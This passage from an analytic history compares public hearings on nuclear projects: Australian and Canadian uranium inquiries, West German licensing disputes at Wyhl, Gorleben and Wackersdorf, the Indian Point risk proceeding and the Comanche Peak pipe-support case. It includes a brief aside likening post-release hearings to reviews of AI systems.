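Critics of such commissions argue that they legitimise a choice the government has already made. Ministers pick the commissioners and the questions, and can quote or shelve the report as it suits them. Opponents who have taken part then find it harder to reject the result. Brian Wynne made a similar charge about the judge's findings at Windscale, and Porter knew that many people saw his commission as a way of "getting politicians off the hook".

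Ranger fits this account best. As Fraser (1977) pointed out in *Report to the Nation*, the Labor government signed a memorandum of understanding with the companies involved in the mine after it had set up the inquiry. Fraser was a political opponent making a political point, but Labor had tabled the memorandum in Parliament. The commissioners reported that Aboriginal people felt the white man was unlikely to stop after getting so far. Their reasoning gave that fear some support, because they said the treaty might not have mattered at all if Australia had not gone so far in preparing to mine. In November 1978 the Minister for Aboriginal Affairs, Ian Viner, celebrated the mining agreement with the Northern Land Council in a newspaper article. He admitted that Aboriginal people would have preferred no mine, but said of that preference that the inquiry had "decided it should not prevail".

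The objection is right about whether there would be a mine but largely wrong about its terms. The inquiry produced a park, a land title and a permanent scientific watchdog, none of which the companies had asked for. The government could have approved the mine with much less.

Saskatchewan's case is more ambiguous. In 1974 the province had founded its own mining company, which took shares in uranium exploration, so the government that appointed the board stood to profit from a favourable answer. That is a reason to suspect the board's conclusion, but the board may have reached it honestly.

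The objection fits New Zealand poorly, because the planners who had wanted reactors gave them up during the hearings. In Ontario, the commission told the government, which owned the electricity company, to plan for much slower growth. Ministers accepted the advice but rejected the permanent body that could have held them to it. In both places the disputed stations existed mostly in forecasts, so changing plans cost little. At Ranger, companies had already spent millions of dollars.

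But a definite project could also fail. In 1978 another Canadian inquiry considered a uranium refinery planned for Port Granby, Ontario, which became the first project in the country to be rejected on environmental grounds. The applicant, the state-owned Eldorado Nuclear, later built a refinery at Blind River instead. Fox and Bayda did not have the option of another site, because a mine has to be where the uranium is.

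## How did West Germany hear objectors and outside critics?

In West Germany, a company that wanted to build a nuclear plant applied to a ministry of the state where the plant would stand. That ministry, rather than an inquiry inspector or licensing board, examined the design, heard the objectors and granted or refused the licence, under federal supervision. Objectors distrusted the arrangement because the officials chairing their hearing usually worked for a government that wanted the plant. In 1979 the state of Lower Saxony tried something different, paying twenty foreign scientists to criticise a project in front of its premier.

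### Papers, objections and courts

The ministry announced the application and put the applicant's safety report on public display. Anyone could send in a written objection during the display period, which from 1977 onward was two months. The ministry then held an objection hearing (*Erörterungstermin*), at which an official went through the objections subject by subject. The applicant's engineers answered, and objectors could reply and bring their own experts. Nobody testified on oath, and the chair made no findings. After the hearing, the ministry only had to address the objections in the reasons it gave for its decision.

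The licensing authority granted the licence in parts, the first perhaps for the foundations and later ones for the reactor building, the machinery and operation. Before issuing the first part, it had to reach a provisional judgement that the whole plant could be safe. Objectors could not reopen issues that an earlier part had settled.

Objectors could then go to the administrative courts, but only if the plant threatened their own life, health or property. A lawsuit normally suspended the licence unless the ministry ordered the licence to take effect at once. The judges could investigate the facts and call experts, which the British High Court would not have done. In 1972, in the Würgassen plant case, the Federal Administrative Court ruled that protecting people took precedence over promoting nuclear power, although the Atomic Energy Act listed promotion first. The courts heard so many nuclear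 cases that in 1980 the research minister, Volker Hauff, published a guide to 81 of the judgments.

### Wyhl

In 1972 citizens' groups on the upper Rhine collected more than 50,000 signatures in a few weeks against a proposed nuclear plant near Breisach. The project moved to the village of Wyhl, where it drew about 90,000 objections. The hearing opened there on 9 July 1974. Baden-Württemberg was licensing the plant for a utility it largely owned, and the state's premier, Hans Filbinger, openly wanted it built. Many objectors concluded that the officials were defending a decision they had already made. On the second day they walked out, carrying a coffin that represented democracy.

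Objectors lost little by walking out, because their written objections had already secured their right to sue and the hearing could not decide anything. A British objector who left an inquiry would have lost the chance to cross-examine the applicant.

The ministry issued the first partial licence in January 1975. When building began the next month, local people, many of them farmers and winegrowers, occupied the site. The police cleared it, but thousands came back and held it for months. The lawsuits continued, and in March 1977 the administrative court in Freiburg cancelled the licence because the design had no shield to contain a bursting pressure vessel. Alan Cottrell had raised the same accident in Britain, where the applicant only had to show that it would not happen.

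A higher court reversed the judgment in 1982, and the Federal Administrative Court upheld the reversal in 1985, holding that judges should not replace the ministry's assessment of disputed risks with their own. By then the state's leaders had said that they did not need the electricity yet. The objectors lost in court, but because of the delay, nobody ever built the plant.

### The deadline

Objectors could not raise an argument after the deadline, either at the hearing or in court. For example, if a winegrower wrote to the ministry only about the harm that fog from the cooling towers might do to his grapes, he could not later sue over radiation, even if he had since learned a great deal about it. The only exceptions were claims based on a private title such as a contract.

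The rule protected companies from new arguments years into construction, and it gave objectors a reason to speak while the design could still change. But objectors had two months to read a safety report that the company had taken years to write. The courts did ask fairly little of them. A layperson had to say which of their interests was in danger and roughly how, far less than an American contention requires. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the rule in 1982, in a case brought by Sasbach, a village next to Wyhl.

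European law later removed most of the rule. On 15 October 2015 the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany could not limit court review to points that someone had raised in time, because the directives on environmental assessments and industrial emissions promised the public a full review of whether a decision was lawful. The Court still allowed national rules against arguments held back abusively or in bad faith. Germany changed its law in 2017. Authorities may still disregard late objections in their own procedure, but courts can now hear them where the directives apply. The change came too late for anyone fighting a German power reactor, since the last new one had started up in 1989.

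### Mülheim-Kärlich

At Mülheim-Kärlich, on the Rhine near Koblenz, the company rearranged the plant's buildings after the public had seen the plans, and the ministry departed from the procedure by letting it proceed without displaying the new ones. A resident about seven kilometres away asked the courts to halt the work while a lawsuit was pending. After losing, the resident complained to the Federal Constitutional Court.

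On 20 December 1979 the court rejected the complaint, but its reasoning helped later objectors. It held that the constitution protects life and physical integrity, and that a state that licenses a nuclear plant shares responsibility for the danger. Because no court can undo a reactor accident, much of the protection has to come from the licensing procedure. Rules on public participation therefore serve the neighbours' basic rights, and an authority that ignores them may violate those rights. The majority still found the lower court's decision defensible. Two judges, Helmut Simon and Hermann Heußner, dissented because they thought the changes were important enough to require another round of public participation.

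The reactor began generating in 1986. In September 1988 the Federal Administrative Court cancelled the first partial licence because the ministry had issued it for a layout that the company was already changing. The ministry granted a new licence, but the courts cancelled that too, in a final ruling in 1998, because of the earthquake risk. The plant had cost about 7 billion marks and ran for little more than a year. American judges had refused to presume that money already spent would sway officials. The money spent on this plant did not sway the German courts, but they took 13 years to reach the 1988 decision that stopped it.

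### Gorleben

In November 1976 three federal ministers asked Ernst Albrecht, the Christian Democratic premier of Lower Saxony, to name a site for a nuclear fuel centre. New reactors needed a credible plan for their spent fuel. In February 1977 Albrecht offered Gorleben, a village near the East German border. That March DWK, a company owned by the electricity utilities, applied to build stores for spent fuel, a reprocessing plant that would have been the world's largest, and facilities to make new fuel and solidify waste. A federal institute applied to bury waste in the salt dome below.

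Residents had no part in choosing the site. Tiggemann's *The Elephant in the Room* describes the naming of a single place as an attempt to limit protest. Decades later, a draft report by a commission of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, found serious defects in the choice, including a lack of openness and accepted criteria. DWK tried to win local people over. In May 1977 it spent 35,000 marks flying politicians and business people to La Hague, the French reprocessing plant, according to Tompkins's *Alle Wege führen nach Gorleben* (2020). Five members of the local citizens' group joined a DWK-funded visit and complained that they saw only disused sections, a building site and a control room. At a later public meeting, workers from the plant told some of the group about breakdowns and overdue repairs.

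Albrecht wanted to know whether such a centre could be safe in principle before the legal procedure went ahead. Two federal expert commissions, on reactor safety and radiation protection, gave him their opinions. He also commissioned a review by 20 foreign scientists known as critics, in response to what *The Story of the Gorleben International Review* calls public unease. Gordon Thompson, who led the group that analysed hazards, recalls in *Present Relevance of the Gorleben Hearing* (2003) that the state paid the reviewers and gave them a secretariat.

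The reviewers could work from DWK's safety report and the two commissions' opinion. They also sent the commissions written requests for more information about burying the waste and, it appears, sent DWK requests about the centre as a whole. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Gorleben international review* contains these requests. Its catalogue entry gives a US Department of Energy contract number, so American public money probably paid for part of the work.

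The review focused heavily on what could go wrong in storage. DWK planned to pack spent fuel closely in pools of water. If a pool drained, the fuel could heat up until its metal cladding burned. Liquid waste from reprocessing would stand in tanks that needed constant cooling. Jan Beyea, an American physicist, calculated how a large release from such an accident would affect people downwind.

### Six days in Hanover

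The scientists met in Hanover on 28–31 March and 2–3 April 1979, according to *Rede* (1979), the record published by the Deutsches Atomforum, the nuclear industry association. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist and philosopher, chaired the meeting. The 20 reviewers and five German critics faced about 35 scientists who favoured the project. No lawyers took part. Albrecht attended the whole meeting with several of his ministers, whereas Peter Shore had only read Parker's report on Windscale.

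The Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania began to melt on the day the hearing opened. On 31 March a column of tractors from the Gorleben area reached Hanover, and about 100,000 people joined the rally. According to Tompkins, the protesters had timed the march to coincide with the hearing.

One of the foreign critics was Yves Lenoir, an engineer at the French school of mines and a member of Friends of the Earth in France. He attacked DWK's plan to turn liquid waste into glass by a French process. At an existing French plant, he said, worn parts had become too contaminated for workers to remove, and radioactivity had spread into neighbouring rooms. The cleanup took about four weeks. He called the phrase "feasible in principle" a sophistical trick, because it made a process that might work one day seem like grounds for approval now. He was right that the process was immature, but engineers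 later made it work at La Hague and Sellafield, so it was also feasible in principle.

The two sides disagreed less about routine releases than their argument made it seem. Suppose 10,000 people near the centre each received 10 millirem a year, the limit Albrecht proposed, compared with a natural background of about 110. Their combined dose would be 100 rem. A United Nations committee's estimate implied one cancer death for every 10,000 rem, or 0.01 deaths a year, in a group where about 25 people died of cancer each year anyway. The critics' highest estimate gave 0.06. Present estimates give roughly 0.05, which is closer to the critics' figure. By any of these estimates, routine emissions were not a strong reason to refuse the plant.

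### Albrecht's answer

On 16 May 1979 Albrecht told the state parliament that reprocessing and waste burial could in principle be as safe as other industries people had got used to, but that he would not license DWK's design as it stood. He required that no accident be able to release the radioactivity in the plant's stores, which would hold more than 95 per cent of the total. The spent fuel therefore had to stay cool without relying on machines or human reliability. DWK could not keep highly radioactive waste in liquid form during normal operation, and it needed a plan to move dangerous material underground if war came.

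Albrecht then asked whether the country needed the plant. Reprocessing would be worthwhile mainly with fast breeder reactors, and a decision on those was years away. The hearing had established that spent fuel could technically be stored for several decades, so there was no hurry to reprocess it. Much of the population was afraid, and local branches of the Social Democrats and Free Democrats opposed the plant, although the two parties governed in Bonn and wanted it. Albrecht advised the federal government not to pursue reprocessing. He said the political preconditions did not exist, "at present at least", which is more cautious than the usual summary of his answer as technically feasible but politically unachievable.

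He didn't share the protesters' outlook. He told the parliament that the movement against nuclear power was really a protest against the risk in life itself, and that coal mining still killed about 100 people a year. But he thought that where health was at stake, the views of the people directly affected carried particular weight. The Ranger commissioners in Australia had also openly recognised local opposition, but decided that it should not prevail.

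### Review, accident or protest?

Thompson, who took part in the hearing, credits it with considerable influence. He writes that the dense storage pools were one of the unacceptable features and that the risk of war was a major factor in the decision. Germany afterwards adopted dry storage in thick-walled casks, inside buildings designed to resist anti-tank missiles. Albrecht's speech supports Thompson's account only in part. Albrecht did not mention dense packing, though pools that depend on pumps would have failed the test he set. He described war as a remaining risk that called for an additional plan, and he based the refusal on need and public consent.

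The review probably led to the safety conditions and made it easier for Albrecht to defend a refusal, since he could offer storage instead. But it did not persuade him that reprocessing was too dangerous, and a government determined to build the plant could have treated his speech as a list of design changes to make.

The accident's influence is harder to judge. Albrecht mentioned "Harrisburg", as Germans called it, only once, to remark how popular the principle of safety first had since become. He also explained that a reprocessing plant, unlike a reactor, runs a chemical process with no deliberate chain reaction. The accident must have increased public fear, but the fear he described had grown over several years, and some politicians in the rival parties had already turned against the plant. The march to Hanover took months to prepare, so it would have happened anyway.

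The protests and the split in the parties therefore best explain why Albrecht refused in 1979. He also had his own career to consider, since the Christian Democrats were about to propose him for chancellor. In 1982 he agreed to consider a reprocessing plant at Dragahn, in the same county as Gorleben, which would be hard to explain if the review had convinced him that reprocessing was unsafe or unnecessary.

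The utilities could also send their fuel to France. Tompkins reports that they signed contracts with the operator of La Hague in the late 1970s, and the plant expanded to take foreign waste. People living near La Hague were not heard in Hanover on whether they accepted this. The salt dome project at Gorleben continued, and the federal waste company ruled out the site in 2020 on geological grounds. Blowers, in *Gorleben, the power of the periphery*, regards the long conflict there as pivotal to the end of nuclear power in Germany.

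Thompson proposed in 2003 that the United States copy the Hanover method to examine attacks on nuclear plants. Independent scientists would get time and money, lawyers and public relations staff would stay out, and the decision-makers would listen in person. The scientists could debate secret matters in private, which Parker had mostly had to avoid at Windscale. But the method depends heavily on the politician in charge. Albrecht did not have to invite critics, attend the hearing or give reasons, and no court could have ordered him to repeat it.

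### Wackersdorf

The utilities tried again under the ordinary procedure. GRS, the company that advised the authorities on reactor safety, reported that the choice was between Dragahn and Wackersdorf in Bavaria, and that the federal reactor safety commission had approved the plan. DWK chose Wackersdorf in 1985. The Bavarian government strongly supported the plant, and construction was well under way when the state environment ministry scheduled a hearing for July 1988 on a further partial licence.

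*Residual Risk, or the Arrogance of Power*, a documentary film by Verhaag and Strigel (1989), puts the number of people who objected in writing at 881,000. Hundreds of thousands of them lived in Austria. The ministry invited them to a hall in the small town of Neunburg vorm Wald. At one minute per person and eight hours a day, hearing them all would have taken about five years. The ministry closed the hearing after about five weeks, over the objectors' protests. No minister had to attend, and the objectors had to find their own experts.

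The hearing did not stop the Wackersdorf reprocessing plant. In April 1989 the head of VEBA, one of the utilities' parent companies, agreed with the French to have German fuel reprocessed at La Hague, which would cost much less. Work at Wackersdorf ended within weeks.

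## What did the Indian Point hearings settle about risk?

Unlike the proposed plants debated in Hanover and at Snape, two reactors at Indian Point had already been running for years when the NRC opened a special proceeding in 1981 on whether they should continue. The site is on the Hudson River, about 25 miles north of New York City. Consolidated Edison (Con Edison), the city's electricity company, owned Unit 2, and the Power Authority of the State of New York owned Unit 3. Much of the argument concerned a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates how likely various accidents are and how much harm each would do.

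### From petition to hearing

In September 1979, six months after the Three Mile Island accident, the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) petitioned the NRC to shut Indian Point Units 2 and 3 and to decommission Unit 1, which no longer ran. UCS was a campaigning group whose staff included Robert Pollard, an engineer who had resigned from the NRC over Indian Point. In February 1980 Harold Denton, the NRC's director of reactor regulation, refused to shut the reactors but ordered interim safety measures. According to *Indian Point Special Proceeding* (Plaine, 1983), a memorandum by the NRC's general counsel, the Commission neither affirmed Denton's decision nor set it aside. On 30 May it announced a hearing that the law did not require.

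A task force then had a few weeks to advise whether the reactors could run in the meantime. It judged the design about ten times safer than the average reactor's and the site about ten times worse, so the two cancelled out. It thought Denton's measures would clearly reduce the risk, but doubted that the reduction was significant compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. On 15 July the NRC let the reactors keep running. The commissioners said this was not their final judgement and that the board could recommend interim action at any time.

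The commissioners spent months deciding what to ask the board. Commissioner Joseph Hendrie proposed that they judge the plant by the risk to an individual, compared with the risk at other plants. In November they discussed the instructions at the same meeting as an investigation into the flooding of Unit 2's containment building, the subject of the NRC's *Briefing by IE on Current Status of Indian Point-2 Investigation* (1980). In orders of 8 January and 18 September 1981, they put seven questions to the board, which could only make recommendations. They asked how great the risk was from serious accidents, including those the designers had not allowed for, how it compared with the risk at other licensed plants, and how much Denton's measures had helped. Other questions dealt with emergency planning and the consequences of a shutdown.

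### How the owners calculated the risk

The owners submitted their *Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study* in March 1982. It took more than two years and 50 person-years, according to Con Edison and the Power Authority of the State of New York's *Licensees' Comments on October 2, 1984 Commission Meeting Regarding Indian Point* (1984). The work must therefore have begun by early 1980, after the petition but before the Commission announced a hearing.

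Analysts begin a PRA with an event that could upset the reactor, estimate how often it happens, and trace what would follow if each safety system worked or failed. Suppose the electricity grid fails once in ten years, the backup generators then all fail one time in a thousand, and the steam-driven pump, which needs no mains power, fails one time in twenty. Multiplying these gives one melted core in 200,000 years from that chain of failures. The analysts add up the frequencies of all such chains, then estimate whether the containment building would hold, how much radioactive material would escape, and how many people it would harm.

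The owners rarely had enough failures at one plant to calculate a rate, so they used Bayes' theorem to combine the plant's records with industry data and expert judgement. If experience elsewhere is given the weight of 2 failures in 2,000 starts, and the plant's own pumps failed once in 200 starts, the combined rate is 3 in 2,200, or about 1.4 in 1,000. The Power Authority defended this as mathematically rigorous. The combining is rigorous, but someone still has to judge how much weight to give the experience elsewhere.

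Multiplication also works only if the failures are independent. An earthquake that disabled every power supply at once and struck every 5,000 years would add 40 times as much risk as the chain above. Indian Point was well protected against ordinary failures. Each unit had three diesel generators and the site also had three gas turbines, while many plants had only two diesels. But Rowsome and Blond (1983), in *Direct Testimony of Frank Rowsome and Roger Blond Concerning Commission Question 5*, told the board on behalf of the NRC staff that earthquakes, fires and storms completely dominated the risk there. They warned that the methods and data for these events were also the most uncertain in the analysis.

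### One melted core in 2,500 years

Rowsome and Blond estimated that Unit 2 had about a 4 in 10,000 chance of a core melt each year after the owners had fixed some weaknesses. Their estimate for Unit 3 was about the same. The Unit 2 figure is a median, so the analysts thought the true rate was as likely to be higher as lower. At that rate, each reactor would have about a 1.2 per cent chance of a core melt over another 30 years.

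Estimates for other American plants ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 a year, and many were close to Indian Point's. The comparison was unfair to Indian Point because its analysts had considered more kinds of accident. Of the 13 reactors with published studies, including the two at Indian Point, only four had studies that covered events such as earthquakes and fires.

Estimates like 4 in 10,000 were much more uncertain than most people would guess. For ordinary equipment failures, the published ranges spanned from a factor of ten to more than a thousand. Each range was meant to have about an 80 per cent chance of containing the true value. A tenfold range centred on Unit 2's figure would run from about one melt in 8,000 years to one in 800. A thousandfold range would run from one in 79,000 to one in 79. Even these ranges mostly reflected statistical error, and left out the chance that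 the analysts had used a wrong model or missed a possible accident.

Sandia National Laboratories reviewed the owners' study for the NRC. Its reviewers agreed with the study's findings that Unit 2 was vulnerable to a severe hurricane and both units to fire. They also questioned whether the sprays and coolers that protect the containment building would keep working after debris from a melted core fouled them. The NRC staff admitted that the experiments were ambiguous, but calculated that even if the equipment always failed, the predicted risk would not rise much. In a letter, Congress's audit office, the GAO (1983), called the study comprehensive but said the office had briefed congressional staff on problems with using probabilistic risk assessment at Indian Point.

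The board found that the staff's results did not differ markedly from the owners'. This is weaker confirmation than an independent estimate would have given, because the staff had based their estimates partly on the owners' study. UCS and the New York Public Interest Research Group, which appeared together, did not reject PRA either. Their expert on the study, Robert Weatherwax, said that PRAs offered the best models for estimating risk.

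### People, roads and escaping radiation

A core melt does not always harm anyone outside the plant. The staff calculated that if all cooling failed at Indian Point, pressure would burst the containment building in 40 per cent of cases. In 53 per cent, the molten core would melt through the floor first and relieve the pressure into the ground, which would filter out most of the radioactive material. This outcome was more likely because Indian Point's floors were made of an unusual basaltic concrete that gives off less gas when it melts.

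About ten times as many people lived around Indian Point as around the median American site, so the expected number of deaths was about ten times higher. The risk to any one person was no higher, because a person's dose does not depend on how many others are nearby. Rowsome and Blond cited a study that modeled the same reactor, larger than either Indian Point unit, at 91 sites. In that study, the worst kind of release would on average kill 830 people quickly at Indian Point, compared with about 30 at the median site, and later cause 8,100 fatal cancers, the most at any site. With the next largest release, no site averaged more than two quick deaths.

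The dispute about the site therefore came down to how much radioactive material could escape. The owners' witnesses said the NRC's 1970s method overstated releases by at least a factor of 1,000. By their figures, nobody would die quickly even if people stayed where they were, without shelter, for 24 hours. A staff witness agreed that the method overstated releases. In October 1984 the staff told the commissioners that it was now more confident that the owners' position had some merit.

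The staff's estimate of quick deaths also assumed that everyone stayed outdoors for 24 hours after the release. *Licensees' Comments on September 5, 1984 Commission Meeting Regarding Indian Point* (1984), by Con Edison and the Power Authority of the State of New York, attributed 96 per cent of the calculated risk of quick death at Unit 2 to this assumption, which the staff themselves called extremely pessimistic. The assumption had some basis, because an earthquake or hurricane that wrecked the plant might also block the roads, and such events dominated the risk. Rockland County, across the river, had gone to court over evacuation. In May 1983 a federal appeals court found that the emergency plan still had several deficiencies, but that the NRC had acted within its discretion in not closing the reactors, according to a summary in ELR's *Rockland, County of v. NRC* (1983).

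### The Commission narrows the questions

The order of September 1981 required any witness who described a release of radiation to say how likely it was at Indian Point in particular. On 27 July 1982 the commissioners ruled that the board had not enforced this requirement when it accepted contentions and testimony, and told it to reconsider every contention. The board asked for clarification, and the commissioners issued a further order on 17 September.

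The rule was reasonable in principle, since how much to worry about a disaster depends on its likelihood as well as its size. But it suited the owners, who had just finished a study that estimated probabilities. Jan Beyea, who had calculated the effects of a large release at Gorleben, did the same for Indian Point with his colleague B. Palenik. The staff replied that it was hard to assign probabilities to their results, because the releases they had assumed were not meant to represent these reactors. To supply a probability, intervenors would have had to find a flaw in the owners' study or do their own.

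Louis Carter, the board's first chairman, left during 1982. James Gleason had replaced him by 17 December, the date of Con Edison and the Power Authority of the State of New York's *Licensees' Response to Parents Concerned About Indian Point Motion to Compel Discovery* (1982). The change came within months of the Commission overruling the board, which suggests but does not prove a connection. In April 1983, Clergy, Religious and Laity Concerned About Indian Point, a group of local religious leaders, held what it called an alternate hearing at the White Plains library, open to everyone.

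### A vent for the containment

UCS and the research group also proposed a remedy. Gordon Thompson, who had led the hazards group at Gorleben, and Steven Sholly of UCS recommended a filtered vent, which would let gas out through filters before the pressure could burst the building. The Barsebäck plant in Sweden was due to have one by 1986, but no American commercial reactor had one. The owners replied that Barsebäck had a different kind of reactor in a building less than half the size, that a vent might cost as much as $100 million, and that nobody had analysed one for Indian Point. Thompson conceded that the vent might need more research.

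The owners also argued that a vent would do nothing about accidents that bypassed the containment building, and they attributed over 90 per cent of the risk of quick death to such accidents. This was true but did not account for cancer deaths. The staff calculated that virtually all of those deaths, and virtually all of the property damage outside the plant, would result from the building bursting under pressure, which a vent is meant to prevent. The stronger argument against a vent was that the total risk was already small and that a vent could create new dangers.

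### The board divides

In their report of 24 October 1983, all three judges agreed that the reactors posed no undue risk to the public and that the owners did not need to install filtered vents for now. They recommended some smaller measures, including a monitor to detect loose parts in Unit 3 and a "safety assurance program" at both units.

To support the finding on risk, Con Edison (1984) quoted the staff's estimate that severe accidents accounted for 2.5 parts per million of the average risk of accidental death within 50 miles. Its lawyer then converted this into a percentage that was a hundred times too small. Averaging over 50 miles understates the risk to the nearest residents, who would suffer most of the deaths soon after an accident. For people living near the plant, the group covered by the NRC's draft safety goal, the owners put the share at one part in 70,000, which is about six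 times higher but still 70 times below the goal.

The two technical judges, Oscar Paris and Frederick Shon, worried about relying on averages of this kind. An accident that kills one person every thousand years and an accident that kills a thousand people every million years both average one death per thousand years, but few people think they are equally bad. The majority therefore recommended that the Commission require the risk to fall as the possible consequences rose, at Indian Point and at sites such as Zion, Limerick and Salem, but gave no formula. If the Commission had squared the number of deaths, for example, and tolerated the smaller accident once in a thousand years, it would have tolerated the larger one only once in a billion years.

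Gleason dissented, arguing that the proposal singled out a few sites although the intervenors' expert had conceded that 25 sites could have accidents with severe consequences. He also thought it required absolute protection, when the Atomic Energy Act required only adequate protection, and that it considered consequences without their probabilities, which the Commission had forbidden. Paris and Shon replied that they wanted the Commission to take low probabilities into account, but to be careful about looking only at the product of probability and consequence.

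Con Edison raised a better objection than any of Gleason's, which was that equalising expected deaths between reactors gives their neighbours unequal protection. Suppose two identical reactors each give every neighbour a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year, but one has 10,000 neighbours in the country and the other has 100,000 in a city. To equalise the expected deaths, the owner of the city reactor must make it ten times safer, and each country neighbour then runs ten times the risk of each city neighbour. The majority had not discussed this. They could have answered that making the city reactor safer leaves people in the country no worse off, and that a given safety device protects more people where more people live. That would have been a good reason to spend more on safety at Indian Point, but not to call its existing risk unacceptable.

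In *NRC Staff Response to the Commission's Order of July 30, 1984*, Moore (1984) sided with Gleason on behalf of the staff. She pointed out that the staff had already presented curves showing, for each number of deaths, how likely an accident was to kill at least that many. The curves resolve the complaint that averages hide large accidents, but a regulator can't determine from them how much extra weight to give such accidents, which was what the majority had asked the Commission to decide.

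### The decision of 1985

In its decision of 7 May 1985, the Commission let the reactors keep running. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1985) lists the tasks it gave its staff. They were to study whether high winds could damage the buildings that housed Unit 2's diesel generators and controls, follow research on filtered vents, and report within 60 days on whether the emergency planning deficiencies found by the board and the Commission had been corrected. The list includes neither the safety assurance programme nor a stricter standard for populous sites.

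The Commission also cancelled Denton's 1980 measures wherever no other rule required them. The board had found that their benefit was small and that nobody could quantify it, much as the task force had thought three years earlier. Varga (1985) sent Con Edison the details for Unit 2. The NRC withdrew 13 items outright and recorded 18 as complete and irreversible. Overlapping requirements for other reactors replaced another eight. The petition to close the plant ended after five and a half years with fewer special requirements than the NRC had imposed in its first response.

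In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals with numerical limits on the average risk to people near a plant. A reactor near a city therefore has to meet the same limits as a remote one. This is closer to Hendrie's position in 1980 than to that of Paris and Shon.

### What a hearing adds once a plant is running

A hearing on an existing plant has the great advantage that analysts can inspect the actual buildings, as they could at Indian Point, whereas objectors at Sizewell had to criticise a design that kept changing. The Indian Point analysts found that the control room of Unit 2 stood so close to a building of Unit 1 that an earthquake might knock them together, and Con Edison put padding between them. The owners also reduced the danger from fire, and Con Edison agreed to shut down Unit 2 when a hurricane threatened. The advantage of examining a finished system is an argument for similar hearings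 on AI systems after release, though it is hard to give the Indian Point hearing much credit for the repairs.

The owners told the NRC about these changes when they submitted their study, before the main testimony on risk. The judges attributed the improvements to the study and the Sandia review. Studies of other plants, most of which had no such hearing, also found plant-specific weaknesses that the owners could usually fix cheaply. The NRC cited this experience when it announced a plan to examine every American plant for such weaknesses. The prospect of cross-examination may have made the Indian Point analysts more careful, but the NRC could have ordered the study and the outside review without a hearing.

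The hearing made public the assumptions behind the risk figures, so the intervenors could question them and the commissioners later had to ask about them. The board's findings on emergency planning also led to an order to follow them up. But some of the evidence changed after the record closed. The staff had told the board that an earthquake collapsing the containment was one of the main ways an accident could kill people quickly. In October 1984 they told the commissioners that they had exaggerated this threat.

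The judges could only make recommendations, and they had little influence over the final decision. British inspectors could only recommend too, but the minister usually decided before the plant was built. The NRC's commissioners had already found the risk tolerable in 1980 and would have had to reverse themselves to close the plant. Delay also hurt the owners less than it hurts an applicant for a new plant, because they went on selling electricity throughout, although by 1984 they were complaining of a "never ending process".

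New York State had more success in an ordinary licensing case, when the reactors' later owner, Entergy, asked to renew their licences. Lyman (2016), in *Indian Point and a Victory for Sound Science at the NRC*, reported for UCS that on 4 May 2016 the commissioners overturned a board ruling that had accepted the staff's analysis of severe accidents. The state's attorney general said that the commissioners had ordered the staff to redo the analysis, and that Entergy and the staff had systematically undercounted the costs of such accidents. In January 2017 Entergy agreed with the state to close the plant early, and the last reactor shut down in April 2021.

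## How did a citizens' group change Comanche Peak?

Unlike the judges at Indian Point, who could only advise, a board hearing an ordinary contested licence can withhold approval. At Comanche Peak, in Texas, the plant's opponent was the Citizens Association for Sound Energy (CASE), which Juanita Ellis, a former church secretary, ran from her kitchen table in Dallas. In December 1983 the board refused to approve the plant until its owner, Texas Utilities, showed that the design was sound. The company spent the next several years reinspecting and largely redesigning the plant, and in 1988 agreed to pay $10 million as the case ended.

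### The last intervenor

Texas Utilities, which had never built a nuclear plant, hired Brown & Root to build two reactors near Glen Rose, about 80 miles from Dallas, and the New York firm Gibbs and Hill to design them. Construction began in autumn 1974, and the company expected to finish by 1980 for $779 million, according to Texas Monthly. Ellis had founded CASE with five others in January 1974, after reading an article in a gardening magazine about federal insurance for nuclear accidents. Soon afterwards one of the founders, an airline pilot, discovered that the state police had opened a file on him as a "subversive" for his views on nuclear power.

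In February 1979 the NRC announced that people could request a hearing on the operating licence. The chronology in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1989) shows that a licensing board admitted three groups: CASE, Citizens for Fair Utility Regulation (CFUR) and the community organisation ACORN. In 1980 the board accepted 25 contentions. ACORN withdrew in July 1981 and CFUR in March 1982. By 1984 only contention 5 remained. It concerned quality assurance, the checks a company uses to make sure that a plant is designed and built correctly and that mistakes are corrected.

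Ellis had no engineering training and, for most of the case, no lawyer. She left her job at an insurance company in 1982 to work on the case. Her husband wheeled boxes of documents into the hearing room, and she sometimes found memos in them that the company's own lawyers could not locate. When CASE asked for the hearing, it had no plant worker willing to testify.

### One defect, from complaint to redesign

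In the summer of 1982 Ellis got a phone call from Mark Walsh, who had just resigned as an engineer at Comanche Peak because he could not persuade his superiors that some pipe supports were defective. Jack Doyle, another former engineer there, backed his claim with stacks of documents.

Pipe supports are steel braces that hold up the miles of piping in a reactor, including the pipes that carry cooling water to the core. They must restrain a pipe if it shakes, but the steel also needs room to expand when it gets hot. According to Surratt's *Critical Compromise*, CASE's main complaint was that Texas Utilities had not established whether tens of thousands of supports could withstand the stress of expansion during an accident. If steam from a broken pipe heats a steel brace by 100°C and both its ends are fixed rigidly to concrete, the brace cannot lengthen, so it is compressed instead. The stress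 is σ = EαΔT, where E is the stiffness of the steel, α is how much it expands per degree and ΔT is the temperature rise. Typical values give 200,000 × 0.000012 × 100 = 240 megapascals, about the point at which ordinary structural steel begins to deform permanently. Real walls and bolts give a little, so the true figure would be lower, but an engineer has to check it.

Walsh, Doyle and later witnesses also described supports that could rotate or slide along the pipe, supports that were missing, and supports that the pipe was holding up. If enough supports failed, a pipe might break and the core might lose its cooling water.

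The NRC staff looked into the two engineers' allegations and reported in February 1983. In March, before the board ruled, the staff told Texas Utilities that the company would have to provide some added assurance that the plant matched its application, according to an NRC hearing transcript.

The board went further on 28 December 1983. The company treated the design of supports as a process of successive corrections, in which an early error might be caught later, but the judges were not satisfied that it had a working system for identifying, recording and correcting such errors. Peter Bloch, who chaired the board, said the allegations called the design of the whole plant into question. *The Co-opting of CASE* (Aronson, 1989) reports that the board also rebuked the NRC staff for "acquiescing" in sloppy design and construction.

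Contention 5 concerned quality assurance as a whole, so CASE could use the bad pipe supports as evidence that other parts might be bad too. If CASE had only been allowed to argue about the supports, the company could have ended the dispute by repairing them.

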